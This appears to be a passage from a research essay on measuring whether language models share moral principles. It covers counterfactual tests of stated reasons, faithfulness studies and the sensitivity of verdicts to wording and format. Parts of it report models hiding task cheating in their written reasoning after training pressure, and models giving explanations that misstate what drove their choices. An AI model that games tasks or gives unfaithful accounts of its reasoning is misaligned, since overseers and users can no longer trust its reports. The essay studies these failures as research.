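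A researcher who describes a panel's "shared view" of Ruth therefore has to say which question the panel answered. The usual agreement scores won't reveal the problem, because the models split two to one on all three questions, so one pair in three agrees on each. Models A and B also reach the same verdict while disagreeing about both premises, which is one more way for the same verdict to have different grounds. Publishing each model's answers to all three questions would be better than publishing only the majority's.

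### Same principles, different verdicts

All three models in the table accept the principle that breaking a binding promise without a good excuse is wrong. Model C reaches a different verdict because it disagrees with model A about the excuse and with model B about the promise. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found a similar pattern within individual models, where verdicts differed between languages although the reasoning mostly relied on the same ethical frameworks.

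Sometimes the difference is about facts. Two models might both follow the welfare rule, but one assumes that Paul hurt his back carrying the furniture and the other that he was only tired. In Dietrich and List's terms, both models consider the same properties and rank sets of them the same way, but they disagree about which properties the act has. A researcher can test this explanation by adding the missing fact to the description. If the verdicts match once the description says that Paul was only tired, the models had been judging different situations.

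If the verdicts still differ, the models may be weighing the same considerations differently. A researcher can test this by changing one consideration in small steps and recording where each model changes its verdict. For example, the neighbour might need a lift for a routine check-up, a painful tooth, a broken arm or a suspected heart attack. If model A starts to excuse Ruth at the tooth and model B only at the heart attack, both give weight to the promise and to the neighbour's need, but model B gives relatively more to the promise. They would still agree about the check-up and the heart attack, so a test with only those two cases would miss the difference.

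### If the verdicts always matched

People who use models only for their verdicts might reply that a difference in principles is harmless as long as the verdicts always match. Instrumentalists in the philosophy of science hold a similar view. They think a theory only has to fit the observations, so it matters little which of two equally well-fitting theories we choose. Dietrich and List think that anyone who cares about moral reasons should reject the equivalent view in ethics, because we want to know how we should act and why.

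Even someone with no interest in the models' reasons needs their verdicts to match in every case that could arise, including cases in which the facts or the models' beliefs have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. A utilitarian thinks right acts are those that maximise happiness. A believer thinks right acts are those that God wills, and that God, being good, wills us to maximise happiness. They agree about every act. But if the believer became convinced that God wills us to torture children for fun, she would have to call this right, and the utilitarian would not.

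Models could differ in the same way. Suppose one model recommends whatever its operator's policy requires and another recommends whatever is best for the customer. As long as the policy requires what is best for the customer, they give the same advice, and a test run during that time would find no disagreement. If the operator then changed the policy to favour its own products, their advice would diverge.

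The reply also depends on nobody using the reasons. A person who asks a model about a broken promise usually gets an explanation with the verdict and may apply that explanation to other cases. If Ruth is told that missing the move was wrong because Paul suffered, she may conclude that she can break her next promise as long as nobody gets hurt. If she is told that it was wrong because she had given her word, she will probably conclude that she should keep her next promise even if breaking it would hurt nobody.

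The reply is more convincing for narrow uses. A company replacing one content filter with another may need only the decision to allow or block each message, so it has little reason to care whether the two filters follow the same principle, provided that their disagreements are tolerable. It can draw messages at random from its own traffic, calculate the upper limit on the disagreement rate, and repeat the test when the traffic changes. If the filters agree on all 100 messages in a sample, the limit still allows for nearly 30,000 disagreements among a million messages a day.

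### Choosing cases on which principles diverge

When the aim is to find out which principles models follow, a few well-chosen cases can be more useful than hundreds of random ones. The researcher begins with a list of candidate principles and looks for features that have always occurred together in the cases so far. For the welfare rule and the promise rule, these are a broken promise and a loss of welfare. Case 7 has the broken promise without the loss. An eighth case could have the loss without the promise: Ruth, who has promised Paul nothing, plays loud music through the night before his exam. Those two cases are enough to separate all four of the rules that fit the first six:

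| Rule | Case 7: broken promise, no loss | Case 8: loss, no promise |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare rule | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Promise rule | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Wrong only if there is both a broken promise and a loss | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Wrong if there is either | Wrong | Wrong |

Each yes-or-no case at most doubles the number of rules a test can distinguish, so three cases can separate up to eight rules and ten cases up to 1,024. Researchers should write down what each rule predicts before asking the models. Otherwise they can easily find an explanation afterwards that makes any verdict fit a favoured rule.

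The philosophers' examples suggest other features to vary. Sen's cake shows the value of adding or removing an option while leaving the others unchanged. Abe's choice separates a rule that requires each person to keep their own promises from one that requires everyone to minimise broken promises. Changing who makes the choice can also separate rules. In a case by Bernard Williams, which Dietrich and List analyse, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people but offers to spare nine if a passer-by, Jim, kills one. A rule that minimises deaths requires Jim to accept, while a rule that forbids killing requires him to refuse. Both rules forbid the captain to kill people he could spare, so asking only about him would not separate them. Since models may have memorised answers to famous cases, a researcher should write new ones with the same structure.

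Separating cases also need careful wording. A model that follows the welfare rule could condemn Ruth in case 7 if it assumed that Paul would remember the promise and trust her less. The description should rule this out, and the researcher can check by asking each model separately whether anyone ended up worse off. If a model answers that Paul did, its verdict doesn't distinguish between the two rules. Using several cases with the same structure also reduces the chance that an odd detail in one decides the result.

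Cases on which candidate principles give different verdicts can rule some of those principles out, though estimating how often models disagree in ordinary use still requires a random sample. If two models both answer "wrong" in case 7 and "not wrong" in case 8, neither follows the welfare rule. Both may follow the promise rule, or one may follow a rule that only promises to friends are binding, since that rule fits all eight cases equally well. To distinguish these possibilities, the next case should involve a promise to a stranger.

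## Are a model's stated reasons the ones that decide its verdict?

If we ask two models why they condemn Ruth, both may reply that Paul suffered. They may still follow different principles, because a model can give a plausible reason for a verdict that something else determined, as Toulmin suspected the commissioners had done. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what determined the verdict. If the reasons are unfaithful, matching explanations show only that the models justify their verdicts in the same way.

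Companies tune models to give answers that people rate highly, and raters may prefer explanations that mention harm, rights and dignity. Models from different companies could therefore learn to give similar explanations even if they reach their verdicts differently.

### Changing the cited feature

Researchers can check a stated reason with a *counterfactual test*, which compares a case with a version that differs in one respect:

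1. Give the model the case several times, and record its verdicts and the reason it cites.
2. Rewrite the case so that the cited feature is missing or reversed, and leave the rest alone.
3. Ask again in a new conversation, and count how often the verdict changes.
4. Restore the cited feature, remove one that the model did not cite, and ask again.

Suppose two models both say that Ruth did wrong because Paul had to carry everything alone. Out of 20 runs per version, they answer "wrong" this many times:

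| Version of the case | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 19 |
| Ruth breaks her promise, but movers do the work | 3 | 18 |
| Ruth never promised, but Paul carries everything alone | 17 | 4 |

Model A's verdict depends on the reason it gave, while Model B's depends on the promise, which it did not mention. Both models gave the same verdict and the same reason, so only the rewritten cases show this difference. Step 4 is needed because some models change their verdicts after almost any edit. If removing an uncited feature has just as much effect, a change at step 3 is weak evidence that the verdict depends on the cited feature.

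A verdict can also stay the same when the cited reason did count. If a model would condemn Ruth for the harm alone or for the broken promise alone, removing one of them won't change its verdict. The researcher can remove both together, or ask the model to rate how wrong Ruth's act was from 0 to 100. That rating might fall from 90 to 70 when one reason is removed.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automatic version of this test. The model lists the words behind its answer, software blanks them out, and the model answers again. This is quick, but a model that sees a gap where "promised" used to be may guess the missing word. *RFEval* (2026) edits the reasoning instead of the case. It inserts reasoning that supports the opposite conclusion and checks whether this affects what the model writes next.

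Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report a moral dilemma in which GPT-5.2's stated principle clearly failed to explain its choices. The model had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the same principle required the car to continue and kill the women, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question. A study that compared only the original answers would have recorded that the models agreed on both the verdict and the reason, even though the stated reason explained neither model's choices.

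### Named reasons and inferred priorities

Researchers can infer what drives a model's choices from hundreds of them, rather than testing one case at a time, and compare the result with what the model says. Freedman and Toni did this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), using choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high. Four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

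For each model and topic, Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each attribute carried:

log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁ × d₁ + b₂ × d₂ + b₃ × d₃ + b₄ × d₄

Here d is how many levels better option A is on an attribute (from −2 to 2), b is the attribute's weight, and b₀ measures any general leaning towards the option labelled A. The inferred driver is the attribute that contributes most to the choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, their contributions are 1.5 and 2, so safety is the driver even though efficacy has the larger weight.

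On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the models named the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. This gap overstates the unfaithfulness, because Freedman and Toni identified the driver of the choice that the formula *predicted*. When the prediction was wrong, the model had chosen the other option and would normally name an attribute in that option's favour, so a match was nearly impossible. Among correctly predicted choices, the match rate was probably closer to three-quarters (61.0 / 80.4 = 76%). But some of those matches were luck. No option could be better on more than three attributes, so a model that named one of its choice's advantages at random would match at least a third of the time.

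Many of the mismatches also occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally. When Freedman and Toni used the models' actual choices to identify the attribute that contributed most, the models named a different one in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the top two attributes were closest, and in 11.0% of cases in the quarter where one attribute led most clearly.

Freedman and Toni then ran a counterfactual test on 314 cases in which the named attribute and the inferred driver differed. Removing the inferred driver from the description changed the choice in 59.2% of them, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. The named attributes therefore had some influence, but the formula was a better guide to which attribute affected the choice. None of the cases were moral dilemmas, and some of the models, such as GPT-5-nano, were small. But the method would work equally well with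 cases that vary the seriousness of a promise, the harm from breaking it and the excuse.

### Mature-sounding explanations

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the explanations themselves. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including one about a broken promise and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. They collected more than 600 answers under three kinds of prompt and had other AI models place each explanation on the scale of moral development devised by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. The scale sorts people by the kind of reason they give:

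| Stage | What the reasoning appeals to | Typical share of people | Share of model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 15% | 3% |
| 4 | Rules and social order | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | Abstract principles, such as individual rights | 15% | 55% |
| 6 | Universal ethical principles | 5% | 31% |

The top two stages account for 86% of the models' answers and about 20% of people's. Every model averaged between 5 and 6, regardless of size, and the type of prompt made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught the models to use the language of mature moral reasoning without doing the reasoning, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that establishing it would require evidence from inside the models.

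The scale is a weak tool for this purpose. Psychologists dispute whether it measures moral maturity. Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg, who had built it from interviews with boys, undervalued reasoning about care and relationships. Kasat and colleagues also note that the results may be circular, because companies train models to use the kind of language that the highest stages describe. High scores may then show only that the models have learned this language, which the AI judges may also favour. The published figures also conflict. The overall results put 10% of answers at stage 4, but a breakdown by model shows such answers from only two of the 13 models, at about 11% of each one's answers, which would be less than 2% of the total.

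Even if the scores are right, models with the same score may not share reasons. Stage 5 covers many different considerations, so one model could defend Heinz by citing his wife's right to life while another condemned him by citing the pharmacist's right to property. A person who reasoned carefully about rights in all six dilemmas would also score at the same stage every time, so a constant score isn't necessarily a sign of rigid or empty reasoning, contrary to what Kasat and colleagues argue.

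Kasat and colleagues' more direct evidence is that some models, particularly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, paired high-stage explanations with actions that seemed to fit a lower stage. Across all the models, however, explanations and actions were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). The mismatches are also hard to interpret, because the study classified each action as breaking or following a rule and treated rule-breaking as the principled choice. In the dilemma about whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth, nearly all the models followed the rule. A model could do so out of respect for the patient's right to know, which is a high-stage reason consistent with following the rule. A better test would have been to change the feature a model cited and see whether its choice changed.

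### Reasons before and after the choice

A model's written reasons can influence its choice only if it writes them before choosing. Samway and colleagues compared both orders in their 640 self-driving-car dilemmas and found that models cited consequences more often when they explained their choices afterwards. They suspect that a model that chooses first relies on associations from its training and then constructs a justification.

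But the order also affected the choices. When the two groups differed in size, models saved the larger one about 79% of the time if they reasoned first and 64% if they chose first, so the two sets of explanations were partly about different decisions. Models saved more lives when they reasoned first, even though they cited consequences less. This may be partly because Samway and colleagues counted "all lives are equal" as a reason based on duty, and models that cited it often also tended to save the larger group.

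Across models, the share of explanations citing a given reason also better predicted how often a model saved the larger group when the reasoning came before the choice. This is some evidence that reasons given first are more faithful, but it compares models' averages, so it doesn't show that a reason decided any particular case. A model may also lean towards an answer from the start and write reasoning that leads to it. A stronger test would compare the reasons a model gives before and after choosing, in dilemmas where it makes the same choice in both orders.

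A model can also change its stated theory while keeping its verdict. When Madur switched on reasoning, every model changed its theory more often than its verdict, so each must have kept its verdict despite a change of theory in at least 5 to 11 cases, depending on the model. In these cases, the stated theory may have little to do with the verdict. But two theories often support the same verdict, and the stated theories also varied when Madur repeated a question unchanged.

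The wording of the reasoning is only a limited check on the labels. For DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, the theory whose vocabulary was most common in the reasoning matched the label at least 90% of the time. For Claude it matched 24% of the time, but Claude's reasoning texts were short and mostly avoided technical terms, so only 25 of the 286 contained any of the words Madur searched for. Even a match would not prove that the theory influenced the verdict, since a model could use utilitarian vocabulary throughout and still decide on other grounds.

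One theory may also be too few to describe a model's reasoning. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), three models reasoned about moral questions in four steps, and another model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of transitions between steps, and only 16% to 18% of answers kept the same one throughout. These figures probably exaggerate the change. The leading theory typically received only about 35 points, so a small shift could displace it, and one step asked for "multiple perspectives". Still, if a model draws on several theories, no single one is the correct label for its reasoning, which may be why the label changes so easily.

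Research outside ethics shows how much a written explanation can leave out. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) inserted hints into 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. In a simpler keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. A researcher who compares only final explanations may therefore miss influences that appear in the reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

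Training can widen the gap between what models do and what they write. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an analysis from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning, terms associated with cheating on tasks became 61% less common, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. Nobody has shown the same effect for moral explanations, but if companies reward explanations for sounding right, the explanations could become more alike without the decisions behind them doing so.

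### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look for moral concepts in a model's internal calculations. A model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) recorded these numbers while 14 models from four families processed short scenarios about care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The researchers averaged the numbers for the care scenarios, for example, and subtracted the average for the other scenarios to get a *direction*, a pattern of numbers that distinguishes care from the rest.

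All seven models trained only to predict text contained a usable direction for each of the five concerns. The directions also helped separate Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, though sometimes only weakly. Later tuning made care more distinct in one Llama model and sanctity more distinct in a Mistral model, but made all five concerns less distinct in a Qwen model.

Yu and colleagues then added a multiple of a direction to the numbers while a model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, strengthening the direction steadily raised the model's score for that concern, and weakening it lowered the score. The directions therefore influence the model's answers as well as accompanying moral language.

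If two models both have a direction for care, they both distinguish care from other concerns but may weigh it differently. The experiment also doesn't show that a model used its care direction to reach any particular verdict. Adding a direction shows what can influence an answer, which may differ from what influences it without intervention. The questionnaire measured how strongly the models endorsed each concern in general, which may differ from how they judge cases.

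The internal layout also differs between models. Huang and colleagues could best detect the ethical theories in a model's reasoning at layer 63 of 81 in a Llama model, but at layer 17 of 81 in a Qwen model, so researchers can't compare two models by looking at the same layer in each. It would be more useful to repeat the counterfactual test inside each model. Researchers would find the model's direction for harm, suppress it while the model judged Ruth, and see whether the verdict changed. If both models had cited Paul's suffering but only one verdict changed, that explanation would be faithful for at most one of them, unless the model whose verdict stayed the same had a second sufficient reason. Researchers would also have to suppress an unrelated direction, to check whether any interference had the same effect.

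### What stated reasons are good for

A stated reason can be useful even if it didn't decide the verdict. Ruth can check whether Paul really carried everything alone, and she can argue that the promise mattered more or less than the model suggested. If she corrects a factual mistake and the model changes its verdict, that is some evidence the fact mattered. Models sometimes change their verdict after any objection, so a researcher should also try an irrelevant one and compare the effects. A reason can also justify a verdict whatever caused that verdict, and it matters to anyone who relies on models' advice whether two models give the same justification.

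Stated reasons can also help to predict behaviour. Mayne and colleagues showed other AI models one of a model's answers and asked them to predict its answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation. They measured the benefit as the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, which removed about 35% of the errors. Across the 18 models Mayne and colleagues tested, the share of errors removed ranged from 11% to 37%. Even a perfect explanation could not remove every error, because models do not always answer the same question in the same way. For one Qwen model, the explanations removed 36% of the errors, and the researchers estimated that the most they could remove was 78%. They also found that the Qwen models' explanations to users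 were more helpful than the reasoning the models had written for themselves. That reasoning was more than five times as long, so reasoning that comes before an answer is not always the better guide, even when it is much longer.

This defence is weakest for moral questions. The average gain on self-driving-car dilemmas was only 6%, the lowest of the seven subjects tested. For six models, including all four Gemma models, the explanations made predictions worse. Moral explanations therefore may not be informative even if explanations of medical or business decisions are.

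Mayne and colleagues also replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. Across all seven subjects, the borrowed explanations produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. This may be because models from different families decide on similar grounds, so one model's reasons also describe another's behaviour. Alternatively, any sensible explanation may help, perhaps by discouraging the predictor from expecting a change where there is none. Researchers could investigate this using new cases on which the two models disagree. If a model's own explanation predicts its answers to those cases and the borrowed one does not, the explanation contains something specific to that model.

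## How far does measured agreement depend on wording and answer format?

Researchers test a model's stated reason by changing a detail of the case that ought to affect the verdict. They can also change things that ought not to affect it, such as the weather on Ruth's Saturday or the position of the instructions. If verdicts change anyway, the measured agreement between two models depends partly on how the researcher asked.

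### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Suppose two models have condemned Ruth for going to the beach, and a researcher asks again with one change:

| Change | Should the verdict stay the same? |
|---|---|
| The day was cloudy instead of sunny | Yes |
| The answer options carry the labels A and B instead of 1 and 2 | Yes |
| The model has to explain before it gives a verdict | Yes, unless explaining makes it notice something |
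| Paul tells the story instead of Ruth | Usually, though he may mention different things |
| Ruth adds that she has let Paul down before | Not necessarily, because this is new information |
| The instructions tell the model to judge as a utilitarian | Not necessarily, because this is a different question |

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, made the kind of change described in the last row. They told 14 models to answer 27 trolley problems as ethics experts guided by one of ten outlooks, including utilitarianism and loyalty to family. A model that changes its verdict when told to put family first is following instructions, so the change is not a sign of instability.

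### Rewriting 2,939 dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested most of the other kinds of change in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026). They collected 2,939 personal dilemmas posted to a Reddit forum in early 2025. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged who was at fault (the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one) or answered that they needed more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote 11 edited versions of each dilemma, and the same four models gave 129,156 verdicts on these. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited texts and found that all preserved the central conflict.

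| Type of edit | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Adding that the day was unusually warm | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Adding that most people think the narrator overreacted | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint | Replacing "I" with "the main person" | 24.3% |

Some verdicts would have changed without any edit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave each model the original dilemmas three times, and the share of dilemmas on which its three verdicts were not all the same ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek. They concluded that surface edits had little effect beyond this noise. However, a disagreement is more likely among three verdicts than between two. When three verdicts split two to one, only two of the three pairs disagree, so a fairer noise level is about two-thirds as high, or 2.6% for GPT-4.1 and 8.9% for DeepSeek. After surface edits, 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts changed, so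 even trivial edits seem to have affected it, while 8.2% of DeepSeek's changed, which is no more than its noise level.

The 24.3% figure averages the results of two edits, only one of which changed the viewpoint. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other edit kept the first person but removed all references to Reddit and its slang, and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" This changed 21.3% of verdicts. The models also received instructions and answer labels to match each version. Because the original posts were already in the first person, most of the effect probably came from removing the Reddit setting and labels, or from having Gemini rewrite the whole text. Changing the narrator may have added only a few percentage points.

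The persuasion edits are harder to judge because some of them add evidence. When the narrator mentioned that other people blamed them, the share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points, which could be reasonable because those people may know the situation. But adding a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" also raised the share, by 1.9 points, although the narrator's confidence is weak evidence of what happened.

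### Changing the instructions

On 100 of the original dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the stories the same and changed the instructions. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system message, where developers put standing instructions for a model, changed 22.5%. This move changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's.

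These rates are much higher than the 7.5% for surface edits, partly because the two sets of cases differ. The 100 dilemmas were divided equally among four verdicts, as judged by GPT-4.1. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts were the most stable. The smaller set therefore had a larger share of unsettled cases, and more of its verdicts would have changed even if the researchers had only repeated the question.

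In another condition, the models received only the dilemma, with no instructions, and another model sorted their free-form answers into the five verdicts. The sorted verdict differed from the forced one 55% of the time. The share of verdicts that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the answers contained no verdict. Some of the difference is sorting error. On 59 answers that two people also sorted, the sorting model matched one of them 47.5% of the time and the other 55.9%, although the two people matched each other only 67.8% of the time. The sorting model was much more accurate about whether an answer blamed the narrator at all (kappa of 0.79 to 0.90), so the fall in blame is more credible than the 55% figure.

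Free text doesn't have to produce such a large gap. Huang also let models answer in their own words, but described two courses of action and asked them to choose. Two families of AI judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers they sorted, and the decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the same models' numerical ratings. In the Reddit study, models answering in free text were asked for a judgment only if the post itself requested one, and they mostly offered support and practical advice. They may make moral judgments that they don't volunteer, or they may make them only when asked for a verdict.

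### Unstable verdicts with steady agreement

Before any edits, pairs of the four models agreed on 63.4% to 77.3% of the Reddit dilemmas, with an average of 70.8% and a kappa between 0.32 and 0.62. Each of the other models agreed least with Qwen. The edits changed up to a quarter of the verdicts, but according to an appendix to the study, they raised average agreement by only 0.6 points. The first-person version raised it by 3.0 points, and the third-person version lowered it by 0.8.

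Agreement can stay the same when models change their verdicts together. In one dilemma, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models answered that no one was at fault. When an edit replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, all three blamed him, so at least as many pairs of models agreed as before.

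In dilemmas where at least one model changed its verdict, agreement rose by 1.8 points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the edits often moved a lone dissenter towards the majority, but regression to the mean could also have raised agreement. Either way, an agreement score can stay steady while verdicts change, so researchers should report how often each model changed its verdict as well as how often the models agreed.

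### Why Madur's models looked steadier

Madur also tested paraphrases, using ten pairs of scenarios that described the same situation in different words. In each mode, each of the five models gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both versions in 9 or 10 of the pairs. Madur concluded that leading models are highly robust to rewording, which seems to contradict the Reddit study.

The two studies found similar rates of change when the edits were similar. In Madur's study, verdicts matched in 94 of 100 comparisons across all models and modes, so about 6% changed. Madur's paraphrases most resemble the surface edits in the Reddit study, which changed 7.5% of verdicts. The higher rates in the Reddit study came from larger changes to the text or the instructions.

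The cases also differ. Madur's cases were short scenarios with a definite question, while the Reddit posts were at least 1,000 characters long and described messy disputes in which several people might share the blame.

The answer scale also affects how often a model's verdict appears to change. A model with five options can move from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault" and still blame the narrator. About 45% of the changes after viewpoint edits left the narrator blamed or cleared as before. If we count only switches between blaming and clearing the narrator, the rate of change falls from 24.3% to about 13%.

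Ten pairs are too few to rule out a substantial effect of wording. A model that changed its verdict on a quarter of all paraphrases would still have a 24% chance of giving consistent verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs. Madur puts the uncertainty at about 20 percentage points either way, and testing more models on the same ten pairs does little to reduce it.

### The ceiling set by self-consistency

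Even models with identical leanings sometimes disagree, because their answers vary between runs. If two such models each give their usual yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time, they match on only 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which is the most agreement a researcher can expect to measure between them.

The average of 90% isn't enough to calculate this ceiling. If the models always gave the same verdict on 80 of 100 cases and tossed a coin on the other 20, they would still give their usual verdict 90% of the time, but they would match on 90 cases. It is therefore better to ask each model every question twice and count how often it matches itself. If the runs are independent, expected agreement between two models cannot exceed

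ceiling = √(self-agreement of model A × self-agreement of model B)

For example, if one model matches itself 82% of the time and the other 98%, the ceiling is about 90%. Taking the majority verdict from several runs raises this ceiling. With three runs each, two models that each give their usual verdict 90% of the time would match on about 95% of cases instead of 82%.

In the Reddit study, the repeated runs imply that the models would give the same answer twice on about 91% (DeepSeek) to 97% (GPT-4.1) of dilemmas. With that much random variation, every pair of models could still agree on more than 92% of dilemmas, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva observed only 63% to 77% agreement. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement between these models.

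### When models share a format bias

Wording can also make models agree more than their views would justify. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while people did not. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model that answers "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it rather than help has contradicted itself, but two models that do this will agree with each other on either question.

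Suppose two models have unrelated views on 100 yes-or-no dilemmas, so that they would match on about 50 by chance. Both answer "no" to 40 of the dilemmas whatever the question, and answer the other 60 according to their views. They will match on all 40 and on about half of the 60, or about 70 in total. Kappa is then about 0.29, even though their views are unrelated.

Kappa would correct for the bias if each model's automatic "no" fell on random dilemmas. The models would then match on about 58 cases, the number their answer frequencies predict, and kappa would be 0. But Huang found that answer form matters most on close dilemmas, and most models rank the dilemmas similarly. They would therefore often be undecided on the same ones, and in that case kappa doesn't remove the bias.

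Cheung and colleagues also found that the models usually endorsed doing nothing in moral dilemmas, and that this omission bias was stronger than people's. Unlike a habit of answering "no", a preference for inaction could be a moral view, but researchers may mistake it for a different one. If every case in a test offers a choice between doing nothing and breaking a rule to help, two models that prefer inaction will appear to share a respect for rules. Cases in which following the rule requires action would separate the two explanations. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models favoured inaction whether or not acting broke a rule.

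Both biases probably came from tuning models as chatbots. In the last of Cheung and colleagues' four studies, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, and Dolan reports that the version without this tuning showed neither.

Newer models have more varied biases. Huang tested ten of them in 23 configurations and found that answer form had some effect in every one. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off scored −0.70, which indicates a preference for "no". GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no such preference (−0.03), but when the options were labelled A and B, it leaned towards affirming what the question proposed (0.42). In the yes-or-no test, the two Gemini models leaned towards the option listed first, while the Claude models with a sizeable order effect leaned towards the one listed last. Opposite biases will lower measured agreement, so researchers can't assume that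 format always inflates it.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

### Verdicts that should have changed

A model that never changes its verdict on a case may not be responding to its details. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios by altering a few words in each. In one, a person cut off a local elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. GPT-4o-mini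 also rated a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners almost as highly as one to free wrongfully convicted prisoners.

Across the 30 scenarios, the correlation between ratings of the original and reworded versions was 0.54 for people and between 0.80 and 0.99 for the four models. Because the rewording changed the facts, an unchanged rating counts against a model here, whereas in the Reddit study a changed verdict after a surface edit does. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests these questions separately. One test checks whether a verdict stays the same when the order of presentation is reversed, and others check whether the model resists a user's framing and draws the right moral from a rewritten fable.

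The published correlations also show that models agreed less on the reworded scenarios. Every pair of models correlated at 0.98 or higher on the originals, but the correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.92 on the reworded versions. Schröder and colleagues argue that the originals resemble the models' training text, which would explain the high agreement. The originals were also nearly all clearly good or clearly bad, which by itself raises correlations. The models are old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and a version of Llama tuned on psychology experiments), and some of the rewordings are bizarre, such as one about an elderly mosquito and a lift. Current models may well respond to more of the changes. The design is still useful, because models that agree only by reacting to the same familiar words will tend to fail to respond to the same changes in meaning.

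### The same dilemmas in six languages

A faithful translation should not change a verdict, unless the model infers from the language where the people live and what they expect of each other. *One Model, Many Morals* gave 13 open-weight models moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The translated sets had the same reference answers in every language, but the models' scores varied by language, so some verdicts must have changed.

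Another set used dilemmas that native speakers had judged in each language. The models' score for matching the local majority, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The gap could mean that the models apply norms from English-language text everywhere, or that they understand some languages less well, and the scores alone don't distinguish between the two.

The models' reasons seemed to vary less across languages than their verdicts. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in five of the six languages, while duty-based reasoning led in Hindi. But the explanations all came from one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and another model sorted them into ten theories. Such broad labels can hide disagreements. The differences in verdicts are a reason to measure agreement between companies' models separately in each language, since a figure from English prompts may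 not hold in Hindi.

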